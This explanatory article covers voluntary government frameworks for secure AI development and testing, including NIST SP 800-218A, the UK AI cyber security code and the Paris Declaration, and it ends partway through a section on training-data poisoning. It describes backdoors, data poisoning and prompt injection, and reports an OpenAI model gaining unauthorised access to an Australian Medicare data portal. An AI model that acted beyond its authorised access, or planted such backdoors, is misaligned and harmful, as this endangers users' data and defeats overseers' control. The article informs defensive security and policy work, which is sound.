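# Secure development and pre-deployment testing of generative AI under voluntary national frameworks

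## What voluntary frameworks are and who issues them

A voluntary framework is a set of expectations that a government issues or brokers but that companies have no legal duty to meet. Lawyers also call it soft law. Since 2023 many governments have used such frameworks to ask the makers of generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound, video or computer code on request) to build their models securely and test them before release. Some governments have passed binding rules, which a regulator or court can enforce, and the best known of these is the European Union's AI Act.

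Most frameworks distinguish developers, who train or substantially modify generative models, from deployers, who put those models or products that run on them into use. One company can be both. Several frameworks address only developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

### The life of a model

Frameworks organise their expectations by stage of a model's life cycle. The first stage is data collection, in which the developer gathers web pages, books, code, images and other material, some of it under licence, and filters out duplicates and anything the model should not learn from.

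Before training, a language model is a very large set of random numbers. Training software gives it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this over an enormous body of text. The resulting numbers are the model weights. Security guidance emphasizes them because anyone who copies them can run the model.

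After its initial training, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and on scored attempts at tasks, so that it answers questions, uses tools and declines certain requests. Testers then measure what the model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards work. Testing done before release is called pre-deployment testing.

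A company may release a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, or by publishing them for anyone to download, which it cannot undo. Staff often use a model internally well before any customer does. After release, companies issue new versions, fine-tune the model further, add tools and change filters. Any of these updates can change behaviour that earlier tests measured.

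In practice the stages overlap. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for testing at several checkpoints across the life cycle, particularly before deployment. A footnote in the *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) from Canada's industry department distinguishes development from "managing the operations", which is roughly the deployer's work. Development means choosing methods, collecting and processing data, building the model and testing it. Managing the operations means putting the system into operation, setting its parameters, controlling access and monitoring it.

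### Four kinds of framework

Technical guidance is the loosest kind of voluntary framework. A standards body or ministry describes good practice, and developers can adopt as much of it as they like without reporting what they adopt. For example, the US standards body NIST published SP 800-218A in July 2024 to extend its secure software practices to AI models.

Companies that sign a voluntary code publicly promise to follow it. The Canadian government wrote such a code, and customers, journalists and officials can compare signatories' conduct with their commitments. Signatories do not necessarily train large models. The early ones included Cohere, which does, but also BlackBerry, the research institute Mila and a trade association, the Council of Canadian Innovators.

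In a negotiated testing agreement, a government body and a single developer agree on terms for access to the developer's models. These agreements can be far more specific than a public code, but outsiders usually see only a summary. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre within NIST, reached such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and took its present name, CAISSI, in 2026.

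Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act in May 2025 under which businesses are to cooperate with government AI policy, and the state may investigate harmful cases and give guidance. The act is a borderline case of a voluntary framework because it places a legal duty on developers but contains no fines, and no regulator or court can punish a company for ignoring that duty.

### From the White House commitments to the Paris Declaration

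The current series of frameworks began in July 2023, when seven companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to conduct internal and external red teaming (structured attempts to make a system fail or cause harm), protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and report publicly on each significant new model. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on release. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

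The G7 governments issued the Hiroshima code that October, under Japan's presidency. Much of it closely follows the White House text, including the passages on weapons, self-replicating models and limiting access to weights. It adds disinformation and chain reactions that could affect a whole city to the list of risks, and includes new expectations about data quality, privacy and intellectual property. The G7 governments, too, described their code as temporary, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches".

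A third set of promises came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in May 2024. The British government published the companies' pledges as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to AGORA's summary of the commitments (2024), companies are expected to manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so and be open about how they do it. The 16 original signatories came from several continents, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported, and included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure the risks of its models. More companies had joined by February 2025. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union made a more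 general statement at the summit, which Australia's industry department reproduces as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

The United States went beyond voluntary commitments in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used existing emergency-production powers to require developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, and his later orders prioritized American leadership. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), opens by linking that leadership to national security and "dominance across many domains".

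Testing returned to presidential policy on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. The signed order kept most of the May draft but cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days to 30. Industry representatives had argued that the longer period would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

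*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order printed in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. Under a clause with no counterpart in the 2023 commitments, nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. By 2026 the White House was presenting the voluntary approach as the policy itself, whereas in 2023 it had presented voluntary commitments as a step towards law.

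On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed a further text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories include the governments of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. They undertake to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which promises focused on release tend to miss. The declaration creates no authority of its own and names no penalty, although some of its wording sounds like law, such as the commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise.

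### Current instruments in seven countries

These are the main national instruments on secure development and testing. None carries a penalty for a developer that ignores it.

| Country | Instrument | Issuer and date | Addressees | Legal status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SP 800-218A | NIST, July 2024 | Producers and buyers of AI models and systems | Technical guidance | Secure development |
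| United States | Framework under Executive Order 14409 | President, June 2026 | Developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities | Voluntary; the order authorises no licensing | Testing |
| United Kingdom | Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, January 2025 | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Voluntary code | Both; testing mainly for security |
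| Canada | Voluntary Code of Conduct on advanced generative AI | Industry department, September 2023 | Developers and managers of generative systems | Voluntary code with signatories | Both |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI | Infocomm Media Development Authority and AI Verify Foundation, May 2024 | Developers, deployers, policymakers | Guidance | Both |
| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business | Economy and communications ministries, April 2024 | Developers, providers, business users | Guidance | Both |
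| Japan | AI promotion act | Parliament, May 2025 | Public bodies, businesses, citizens | Statute without penalties | Neither in detail |
| Australia | Guidance for AI Adoption | Industry department, October 2025 | Organisations that develop or use AI | Guidance; binding duties announced November 2026 | Mainly testing |
| India | India AI Governance Guidelines | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, November 2025 | Industry and regulators | Guidance | Both, in general terms |

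A framework's intended audience matters as much as its legal status. The American order concerns a small number of frontier developers, while the Australian guidance is mostly for ordinary organisations adopting AI, many of which will never train a model.

### Canada's stopgap

Canada wrote its voluntary code to fill a gap while AI legislation was pending. In June 2022 the government introduced Bill C-27, which contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) for the private sector. The House of Commons gave the bill second reading in April 2023 and sent it to committee. By then ChatGPT had made generative AI a public issue, and the bill was still far from becoming law.

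The industry department consulted for about six weeks from early August 2023, and 92 respondents took part, according to the OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2026). The Logic reported complaints from digital rights groups and academics that AIDA was flawed and that the government had not properly consulted before drafting it. It also noted that the White House commitments went further on some points than the measures Ottawa was considering, including on independent testing before launch. The finished code's 18 measures do include third-party audits before release for systems open to the public, as well as red teaming by developers.

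The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched Canada's voluntary code of conduct for generative AI on 27 September 2023, with immediate effect. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) calls the code "a critical bridge" to the coming legislation. The code is likewise written on the premise that firms should apply its measures before binding regulation under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA).

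AIDA did not proceed after Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes federal regulators relying on privacy, consumer protection, competition and other existing laws, with the voluntary code in support. Work on the code continued after the bill died. National Law Review reported that in March 2025 Minister Champagne announced six new signatories and published a guide for managers of AI systems. The OECD's July 2025 entry for the code lists it as active and non-binding, and still repeats the phrase about regulation under AIDA, although the bill had died by then.

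The federal AI strategy of 4 June 2026, AI for All, did not revive the plan. It announces no general AI statute, according to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026), and a law-firm commentary on Mondaq describes AIDA as unlikely to return under it. The strategy's smaller measures include $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute and its model evaluations, and a proposed certification programme for trustworthy AI (DLA Piper, 2026). Days later ministers introduced Bill C-34, a digital safety bill that does not replace AIDA. It would place a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots, according to Ridder's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). In October the Canadian institute and its British counterpart recommitted to working together, and the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions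 coordinated evaluations as something to explore.

The code was written for an interim period that now has no clear end. The code has no expiry date, and its drafters tied its purpose to a bill that no longer exists.

### Australia's double turn

Australia moved from proposed legislation to voluntary guidance, and has now turned back towards law. In September 2024 its industry department proposed ten mandatory guardrails, including testing, for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. On the same day it published a voluntary standard with almost the same ten items, so that companies could start early. In October 2025 the government issued simpler voluntary guidance, the Guidance for AI Adoption, with six practices. Its national AI plan that December relied on existing laws and a new safety institute instead of the mandatory guardrails. In July 2026 it added an Office of AI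 and "Australian Standards for AI", which *New Australian Standards for AI promise creative protections and datacentre rules* (Gupta, 2026) presents mainly as a matter of creative work and data centres.

The politics changed after an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access in June 2026 to a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a rapid review in September, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation for frontier AI companies and a regulator able to impose significant penalties. He also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, one of which is to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls at every stage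 of development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents rapidly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of safety frameworks.

These are still plans, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) notes that the government has set no date for introducing the bill. Canada's experience is a reason not to treat an announced law as if it had been enacted.

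### Why governments choose the voluntary form

The most obvious reason to issue a voluntary framework is speed. Canada put its code into effect about two months after starting consultation, while its bill spent two and a half years in Parliament and failed. A voluntary text is also easier to revise, which is why the G7 governments described theirs as a living document.

Governments also use voluntary frameworks because they have lacked the expertise to write binding rules. In 2023 there was no settled method for testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and most of the people who knew how to try worked for the developers. The White House acknowledged in its commitments that safety evaluation was "an open area of scientific inquiry". A legislature that writes a test into law before the science is settled may choose the wrong one. This argument has weakened somewhat as governments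 have set up their own testing institutes, but it still applies.

Governments also worry about competition. According to Lennett, Trump said he pulled the May draft because he didn't want a regulatory "blocker" on the American lead over China. The signed order includes language against stifling innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Smaller countries similarly fear that developers will release their models elsewhere.

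A body that issues a voluntary framework may lack the power to make binding rules, in which case its only practical alternative is often to issue nothing. A US president can direct federal agencies but cannot create a general licensing system for AI models without authority from Congress. The G7 cannot make laws for companies.

The standard objection to voluntary frameworks is that they bind only those who agree to them. For example, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the Paris Declaration, and that nobody had explained how its commitments would be enforced.

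Companies that make voluntary commitments can also fail to keep them. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to pre-deployment testing. Politico reported that by late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough in light of this. The government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves", according to *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

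Defenders of voluntary frameworks can answer that few companies train frontier models, so a few signatures cover much of the risk, and that no treaty could have brought American, European, Gulf and Chinese developers under one text as quickly as the Seoul commitments did. That is a fair reply as long as the capable developers remain few and keep signing, but it weakens as more companies reach the same capabilities.

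After Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Senator Bernie Sanders dismissed it as "voluntary" and said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that it was voluntary and wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", as Lennett records. Thierer worried that such open-ended orders give officials ways to press developers on much more than security, with no statute limiting what they can ask.

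## How a secure development process is meant to run

Secure development means building software with few weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and building it so that its maker can find and repair those that remain. NIST's SP 800-218A is the most detailed government text on doing this for generative AI. It adds to NIST's older Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which describes good practice for software of any kind.

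*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) explains that secure development practices need additions for AI because AI blurs the boundary between code and data. In an ordinary program, the code contains the instructions and operates on the data. A chat model, however, may treat a sentence in a customer's message as an instruction, and a batch of training text can change the model's behaviour just as editing the code can change an ordinary program's.

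NIST calls the AI document a community profile, meaning a version of the SSDF for one use, and intends it for use with SSDF version 1.1. NIST wrote the profile because Executive Order 14110 required it, and its *Secure Software Development Framework* page still listed the profile as final in May 2026, more than a year after the order was revoked. The profile defines part of its audience using the order's terms.

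The profile is for organisations that make generative models, organisations that build products on them, and buyers of those products. It covers the work from finding data through training, fine-tuning and evaluation to building a model into other software. It leaves out deployment and operation. It also deals only with cybersecurity, so a developer could follow all of it and still have serious problems with privacy, bias or intellectual property.

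### The four practice groups

The SSDF divides the work into practices and each practice into tasks, which have codes such as PO.2.1. The practices fall into four groups.

"Prepare the organisation" (PO) means having the requirements, people, tools and workspaces in place before work starts. The AI profile extends security roles to data scientists and the staff who run models, and adds continuous monitoring of the machines used to train models.

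The "Protect the software" (PS) group originally covered keeping code safe from tampering and theft. The profile extends it to model weights, training data and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. PS also covers the records and integrity checks that accompany a release.

"Produce well-secured software" (PW) is the largest group and covers design, coding, review, testing and default settings. It includes the profile's only entirely new practice, PW.3, which is for developers to check data for poisoning and tampering before training on it. Poisoning means planting material in a training set to change how the model behaves.

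"Respond to vulnerabilities" (RV) begins with finding weaknesses, including those outsiders report after release, and ends with tracing their causes. The profile adds rules for withdrawing a model or returning to an earlier version, and a reminder that rebuilding a model takes time and money.

The table counts the tasks in each group by the priority that NIST gives them.

| Group | Practices | Tasks | High | Medium | Low | Tasks new in the AI profile |
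|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the organisation | 5 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Protect the software | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Produce well-secured software | 9 | 19 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Respond to vulnerabilities | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the tasks are therefore the same as for any other software. The profile has no AI-specific advice for ten of them.

### Priorities, recommendations, considerations and notes

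A high-priority task is critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. A medium-priority task directly supports that security, and a low-priority task is beneficial but generally no more important than most others. NIST offers these ratings as a starting point for organisations to set their own.

Under each task, the AI-specific advice comes in three strengths. A recommendation (R) is something the organisation should do, a consideration (C) is something it should think about doing, and a note (N) only gives information. Under RV.2.2, for example, NIST recommends setting criteria for when to stop using a model, but lists being ready to stop at any moment and carry on by other means only as a consideration. Each item has its own code, such as "RV.2.2.R2", so a contract can refer to it precisely.

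Booth and colleagues describe the profile as "not a checklist to follow". Organisations should weigh risk, cost and feasibility when deciding which items to adapt or omit, and document which parts of a model their secure practices do not cover. The profile describes what to do but not how to do it, though NIST was considering adding short implementation examples in a later version.

The ratings give low priority to both gathering the information that supports security checks (PO.4.2) and archiving each release (PS.3.1). That ranking is reasonable if the aim is to stop attacks, but anyone who wants to check the work afterwards will depend on those records.

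### An example: fine-tuning a chat model

Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight chat model and fine-tunes it on past support conversations to answer questions from several banks' customers. The company and its mistakes are invented, but the tasks come from the profile.

The company first writes down its security requirements (PO.1.2) and decides who is responsible for what (PO.2.1). It also trains people for their roles, including in the threats to AI models (PO.2.2). These steps produce a requirements document, a list of named owners and attendance records. The attendance records are weak evidence of competence, because staff may have sat through a general course on phishing and still not know that opening a downloaded model file can, in some formats, run hidden code on their machine.

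PW.4.4 calls for checking the downloaded model's integrity and origin, then scanning and testing it before use. The usual integrity check is a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. A log showing that the hash matched the publisher's is good evidence that the company has the file the publisher released, but it is no evidence that the publisher trained the model on clean data.

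Under PO.5.1, the company keeps its training workspace separate from the systems that serve customers, and gives each person and program only the access their work requires (least privilege). PO.5.3 adds continuous monitoring, with alerts for suspicious activity. Access lists, network settings and logs provide evidence that the company followed both practices. But an engineer in a hurry might copy some of the conversations to an unapproved server to fix a bug, and the logs from the approved environment would still look normal because the risky work happened elsewhere.

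In threat modelling (PW.1.1), the team works out who might attack the system, how, and how to design against it. NIST's examples include poisoned data, hostile prompts, stolen weights and badly configured data pipelines. The team might decide that the chatbot must never approve a password reset by itself, since one of the profile's considerations is to keep humans involved in significant security decisions. A qualified person who did not work on the design then reviews it (PW.2.1). The evidence is a dated list of threats and decisions, with the reviewer's findings.

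The threat model becomes outdated if the product changes. If a bank later connects the chatbot to its account system, a hostile message could trigger a transaction, whereas before it could only produce a bad answer. The profile lists updating the threat model for later versions as a consideration rather than a recommendation, so a company could skip the update and still follow every recommendation.

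PW.7.1 and PW.7.2 cover code and model review. The company examines its training scripts and application code, scans the model for malware and backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular phrase or input), and records every problem in its issue tracker. Scan reports and closed tickets serve as evidence of the review, but they are weaker evidence for a model than for a program. A scanner can recognise known malicious code in a file, but a backdoor learned in training is spread across billions of numbers that no reviewer can interpret.

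For vulnerability testing, the company decides which kinds of test to use (PW.8.1), then designs and runs them and documents the results (PW.8.2). Red teaming is one option among several. NIST recommends retesting whenever a developer retrains a model or adds new data sources. The company should end up with a test plan, results and a list of problems with proposed fixes. If it then fine-tunes the chatbot again to make it politer, and ships that version without retesting, the report describes a different model from the one on sale. Recording the tested model's hash in the report would reveal the mismatch if someone compared it with the shipped model's hash. PW.8 does not set a limit on how many problems, or how serious, a model can have and still be released.

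At release the company signs the model digitally so that the banks can confirm their copy is authentic (PS.2.1). It archives the files along with an account of the whole training process and its reasons for choosing the base model (PS.3.1), and it tracks where the components came from (PS.3.2). If the company kept the final weights but lost the script that cleaned the conversations, nobody could reproduce the model or work out what it had learned from.

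The last stage is vulnerability handling. The company needs a policy for receiving reports and fixing vulnerabilities (RV.1.3), a plan for responding to each weakness (RV.2.2) and an analysis of root causes (RV.3.1). Suppose a bank reports a prompt that makes the chatbot reveal another customer's address. The company could block that prompt and close the ticket in a day, but the root cause is that the support conversations used for training contained addresses, and removing them means retraining the model. Either fix would leave the same closed ticket unless the company also recorded the cause, which it could establish only by checking the training data.

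### The 2023 guidelines and the British code

Shared guidance for AI security existed before NIST wrote its profile. In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the American cyber agency CISA led the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 19 international partners endorsed. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are mainly for organisations that provide AI systems using hosted models or outside interfaces, a much larger group than the makers of frontier models. They describe good practice in general terms, without the numbered tasks and priorities of the NIST profile.

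The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) builds on those guidelines. The government consulted on a draft between May and August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported the plan for a code that would become an international standard. Support for individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%.

The final code has 13 principles in five stages of a system's life:

- Secure design (principles 1 to 4) covers staff awareness of AI threats, designing for security as well as performance, threat modelling and human responsibility.
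- Secure development (5 to 9) covers keeping track of assets, securing infrastructure, checking suppliers, documenting data, models and prompts, and testing.
- Secure deployment (10) is about telling users how the system handles their data, what its limits are and how it might fail.
- Secure maintenance (11 and 12) covers security updates and monitoring the system's behaviour.
- Secure end of life (13) covers the disposal or transfer of models and data.

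After the consultation, the UK government added the end-of-life principle and the category of "data custodian" for whoever controls the permissions and integrity of the data.

In the code, the government uses "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for things that are possible. Although the code is voluntary, an organisation that skips a requirement cannot properly say that it follows the code.

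The testing principle says developers "shall" test everything they release as part of a security assessment, which makes this a requirement. It recommends, using "should", that they use independent security testers and share the findings with the organisations that will run the system. A developer can therefore meet the testing requirements using its own staff and without sharing the results.

### From British code to European standard

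The British government always intended the code to become an international standard. It took the text to ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and related technologies, which published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. The 13 principles contain 72 trackable items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI adopted a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and announced it the following month (ETSI, 2026).

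ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps almost all of the British wording, and its definition of end-users still refers to "the voluntary Code". Of its 72 provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 contain only "should". All six provisions on supply chains contain a "shall", compared with one of the five on human responsibility and one of the four on monitoring.

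Under the new status, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The deadline did not oblige any company to follow the standard. ETSI points out that a developer can be a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, but the standard does not state that following it satisfies the Act.

Two documents accompany the standard. One is a guide with examples of how to carry out the provisions. The other, TS 104 216, sets out how to assess whether a system conforms. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. TS 104 216 probably matters more for the standard's credibility, because without an agreed method two assessors could examine the same company and reach different conclusions. The UK government (2025) has promised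 to update its own code and guide to match ETSI's versions.

### How the American and British texts differ

The British code covers more of a system's life than the NIST profile, which excludes deployment and operation. The code also covers user guidance, monitoring and deletion. Both documents address only security. The code does not apply to academics who build systems purely for research, and probably does not apply to firms that sell models without developing or deploying them.

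The texts also divide responsibility differently. In the fine-tuning example, the NIST profile would treat the banks as acquirers, who can agree by contract with the company on who performs each task. In the British code, the software company is a Developer and the banks are System Operators, with their own expectations to meet. The banks shall test the system before deploying it, with the company's help. If the company finds a threat that it cannot resolve, it shall tell the banks, and they shall tell their users. This makes it less likely that a problem is missed because each organisation thought the other was dealing with it.

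The American text is usually more specific about engineering. It names methods for cleaning data and lists things a developer should watch for, such as passwords stored in plain text. The British code is more specific about certain records. Documentation of public training data, for example, should include at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection. The British government also published an *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* with example scenarios and solutions, the kind of help that NIST had only considered adding to its profile.

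An outsider could judge whether a company had done a few of the tasks, more easily under the British code. Under that code, Developers and System Operators shall publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, so anyone can look for it. NIST's equivalent task is to have such a policy, which a company could do without showing it to anyone. Both texts call for hashes that let a recipient check the model's components.

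To check most of the other tasks, an assessor needs access to the company's records and often has to judge quality too. NIST recommends scanning and testing models in accordance with the organisation's own policies, so an assessor could confirm that a company followed its policy even if the policy was poor. Words like "appropriate" and "proportionate" in the British code create the same difficulty. An assessor can verify that a threat model exists and has a recent date, but needs expertise to tell whether it missed the most likely attack.

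### What NIST has issued since

NIST has started several follow-up projects, though most were still drafts when it last reported on them. It is also revising the SSDF itself. It published a draft of *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) on 17 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. The draft adds two practices. PO.6 calls for a plan to keep improving the development process, and PS.4 is about making software updates robust and reliable. NIST planned to finish the revision by 31 March 2026, but in May its website still listed version 1.1 as the final text. The AI profile was written for version 1.1, so it contains neither practice. The lack of a practice on updates is a significant gap for a product that changes as often as a chat model.

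A second project would turn general advice into specific controls. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay is a selection from it, adapted for a particular purpose. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays, which cover adapting and using generative models; using and fine-tuning predictive models; single agents; groups of agents; and controls for AI developers. The developer overlay would link the catalogue to the tasks in SP 800-218A (NIST, 2025). A security team that already uses the catalogue could then see which of its existing controls cover each AI task.

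Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to have a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it issued *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an annotated outline for predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies rather than generating text. On 20 October 2026 the project page still listed no public draft of any overlay. That day's update was a change of name, made after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST says organisations will be free to use "as many – or as few" of the finished overlays' suggestions as they like.

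*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft published in December 2025, applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that now focuses on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. It would give developers a more current list of threats to model than the one in SP 800-218A, which came out in 2024 and covers agents only briefly. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a finished text from October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions during training or testing.

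### Does a good process make a secure model?

The main criticism of these frameworks is that following a process shows diligence but does not show that the product is secure. The company in the fine-tuning example could produce a training register, a threat model, clean scans, a test report and a signed release, and still sell the banks a chatbot that reveals customers' addresses. The British code acknowledges that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply controls. Process rules can also reward companies for producing documents, which is easier than finding difficult flaws.

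The usual reply is that nobody yet knows how to specify the outcome. Booth and colleagues call AI development "still much more of an art than an exact science". A bridge inspector can test against a known load, but no comparable figure exists for how much hostile prompting a chat model should withstand.

A mathematical result from NIST gives this reply some support. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to the guardrails meant to stop a model from producing forbidden content. Gödel showed that a consistent system with a finite set of rules leaves some true statements unprovable if the system is rich enough to express arithmetic. Vassilev, who also helped write SP 800-218A, treats guardrails as a checking system of this kind and proves that any finite set of them lets some prompt through. Adding a rule to catch that prompt produces a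 larger finite set with the same weakness. The proof does not give an attacker a way to find the prompt.

So a framework cannot sensibly require that a model resist every possible attack, but it could require outcomes short of that. In NIST's account of the proof, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates and preparation for quick recovery, so that new exploits require more resources than attackers have. That is an outcome testers can at least estimate, for example by recording how long a skilled team needs to break a model's safeguards. Other outcomes are easier to specify, such as how quickly a company fixes a serious flaw or whether the model it sells is the one it tested. The reply therefore doesn't explain why the frameworks contain so few measurable outcomes.

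Developers would still need the process rules even if outcome tests were good. A tester who does not know the trigger for a backdoor may run thousands of prompts without setting it off. The British code warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all. At that point, a record of where each document came from, and when, may be the only way to find out whether the model learned from the poisoned material.

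## Protecting training data and model weights

Developers can quickly correct a bad line of code, but they cannot directly delete what a trained model learned from a bad document. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the document, which is very expensive for a large model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

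Stolen weights are just as hard to deal with, because a copy works as well as the original and the owner cannot recall it. The thief pays to run the model but not to train it, and RAND estimated that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and usage limits. By RAND's count, at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had permanently leaked by 2024.

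Training data and model weights need somewhat different protection. Much training data comes from public websites, so the main concern is whether someone has altered it. For weights, secrecy matters too. Alteration is still a danger, because an intruder who could edit the weights might plant a backdoor without touching the training data.

### What developers are expected to do with data

Under NIST's AI profile, developers should track the provenance (origin) of all data they use for training, testing and fine-tuning, and document which data have no known provenance. Booth and colleagues accept that provenance is not always known. For example, a developer may know a web page's address and when it was collected, but not who wrote the text. The profile lists publishing the provenance of training data only as a consideration.

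The profile also calls for protecting data from unauthorised access and modification, and for continuously monitoring its integrity. A developer can check integrity by hashing each file on arrival and confirming that the hash still matches before training. NIST gives this protection and monitoring high priority, but lists keeping the data afterwards for reference only as a consideration, "if feasible". That is a weakness, because the profile also notes that reviewing old data can help find the cause of a flaw.

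Screening data before use includes checking for bias and homogeneity as well as poisoning and tampering. NIST suggests methods such as anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and leaves the choice to the developer. It also suggests, less strongly, that people review the data themselves. Developers should also track which models they trained on sensitive material such as health records, and consider limiting access to those models to people already allowed to see the records.

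All of this also applies to fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning sets are usually much smaller than the original training data, so a developer can inspect them more closely. They also affect more directly which requests a model refuses. NIST recommends storing reward models apart from the main model and the data, which makes it harder for one intruder to tamper with all three. A developer that acquires a ready-made dataset should verify its integrity and origin before using it.

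### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, assuming that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of it. If that percentage were 0.1%, larger models would be safer, because planting that much text in a huge dataset is impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

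They trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

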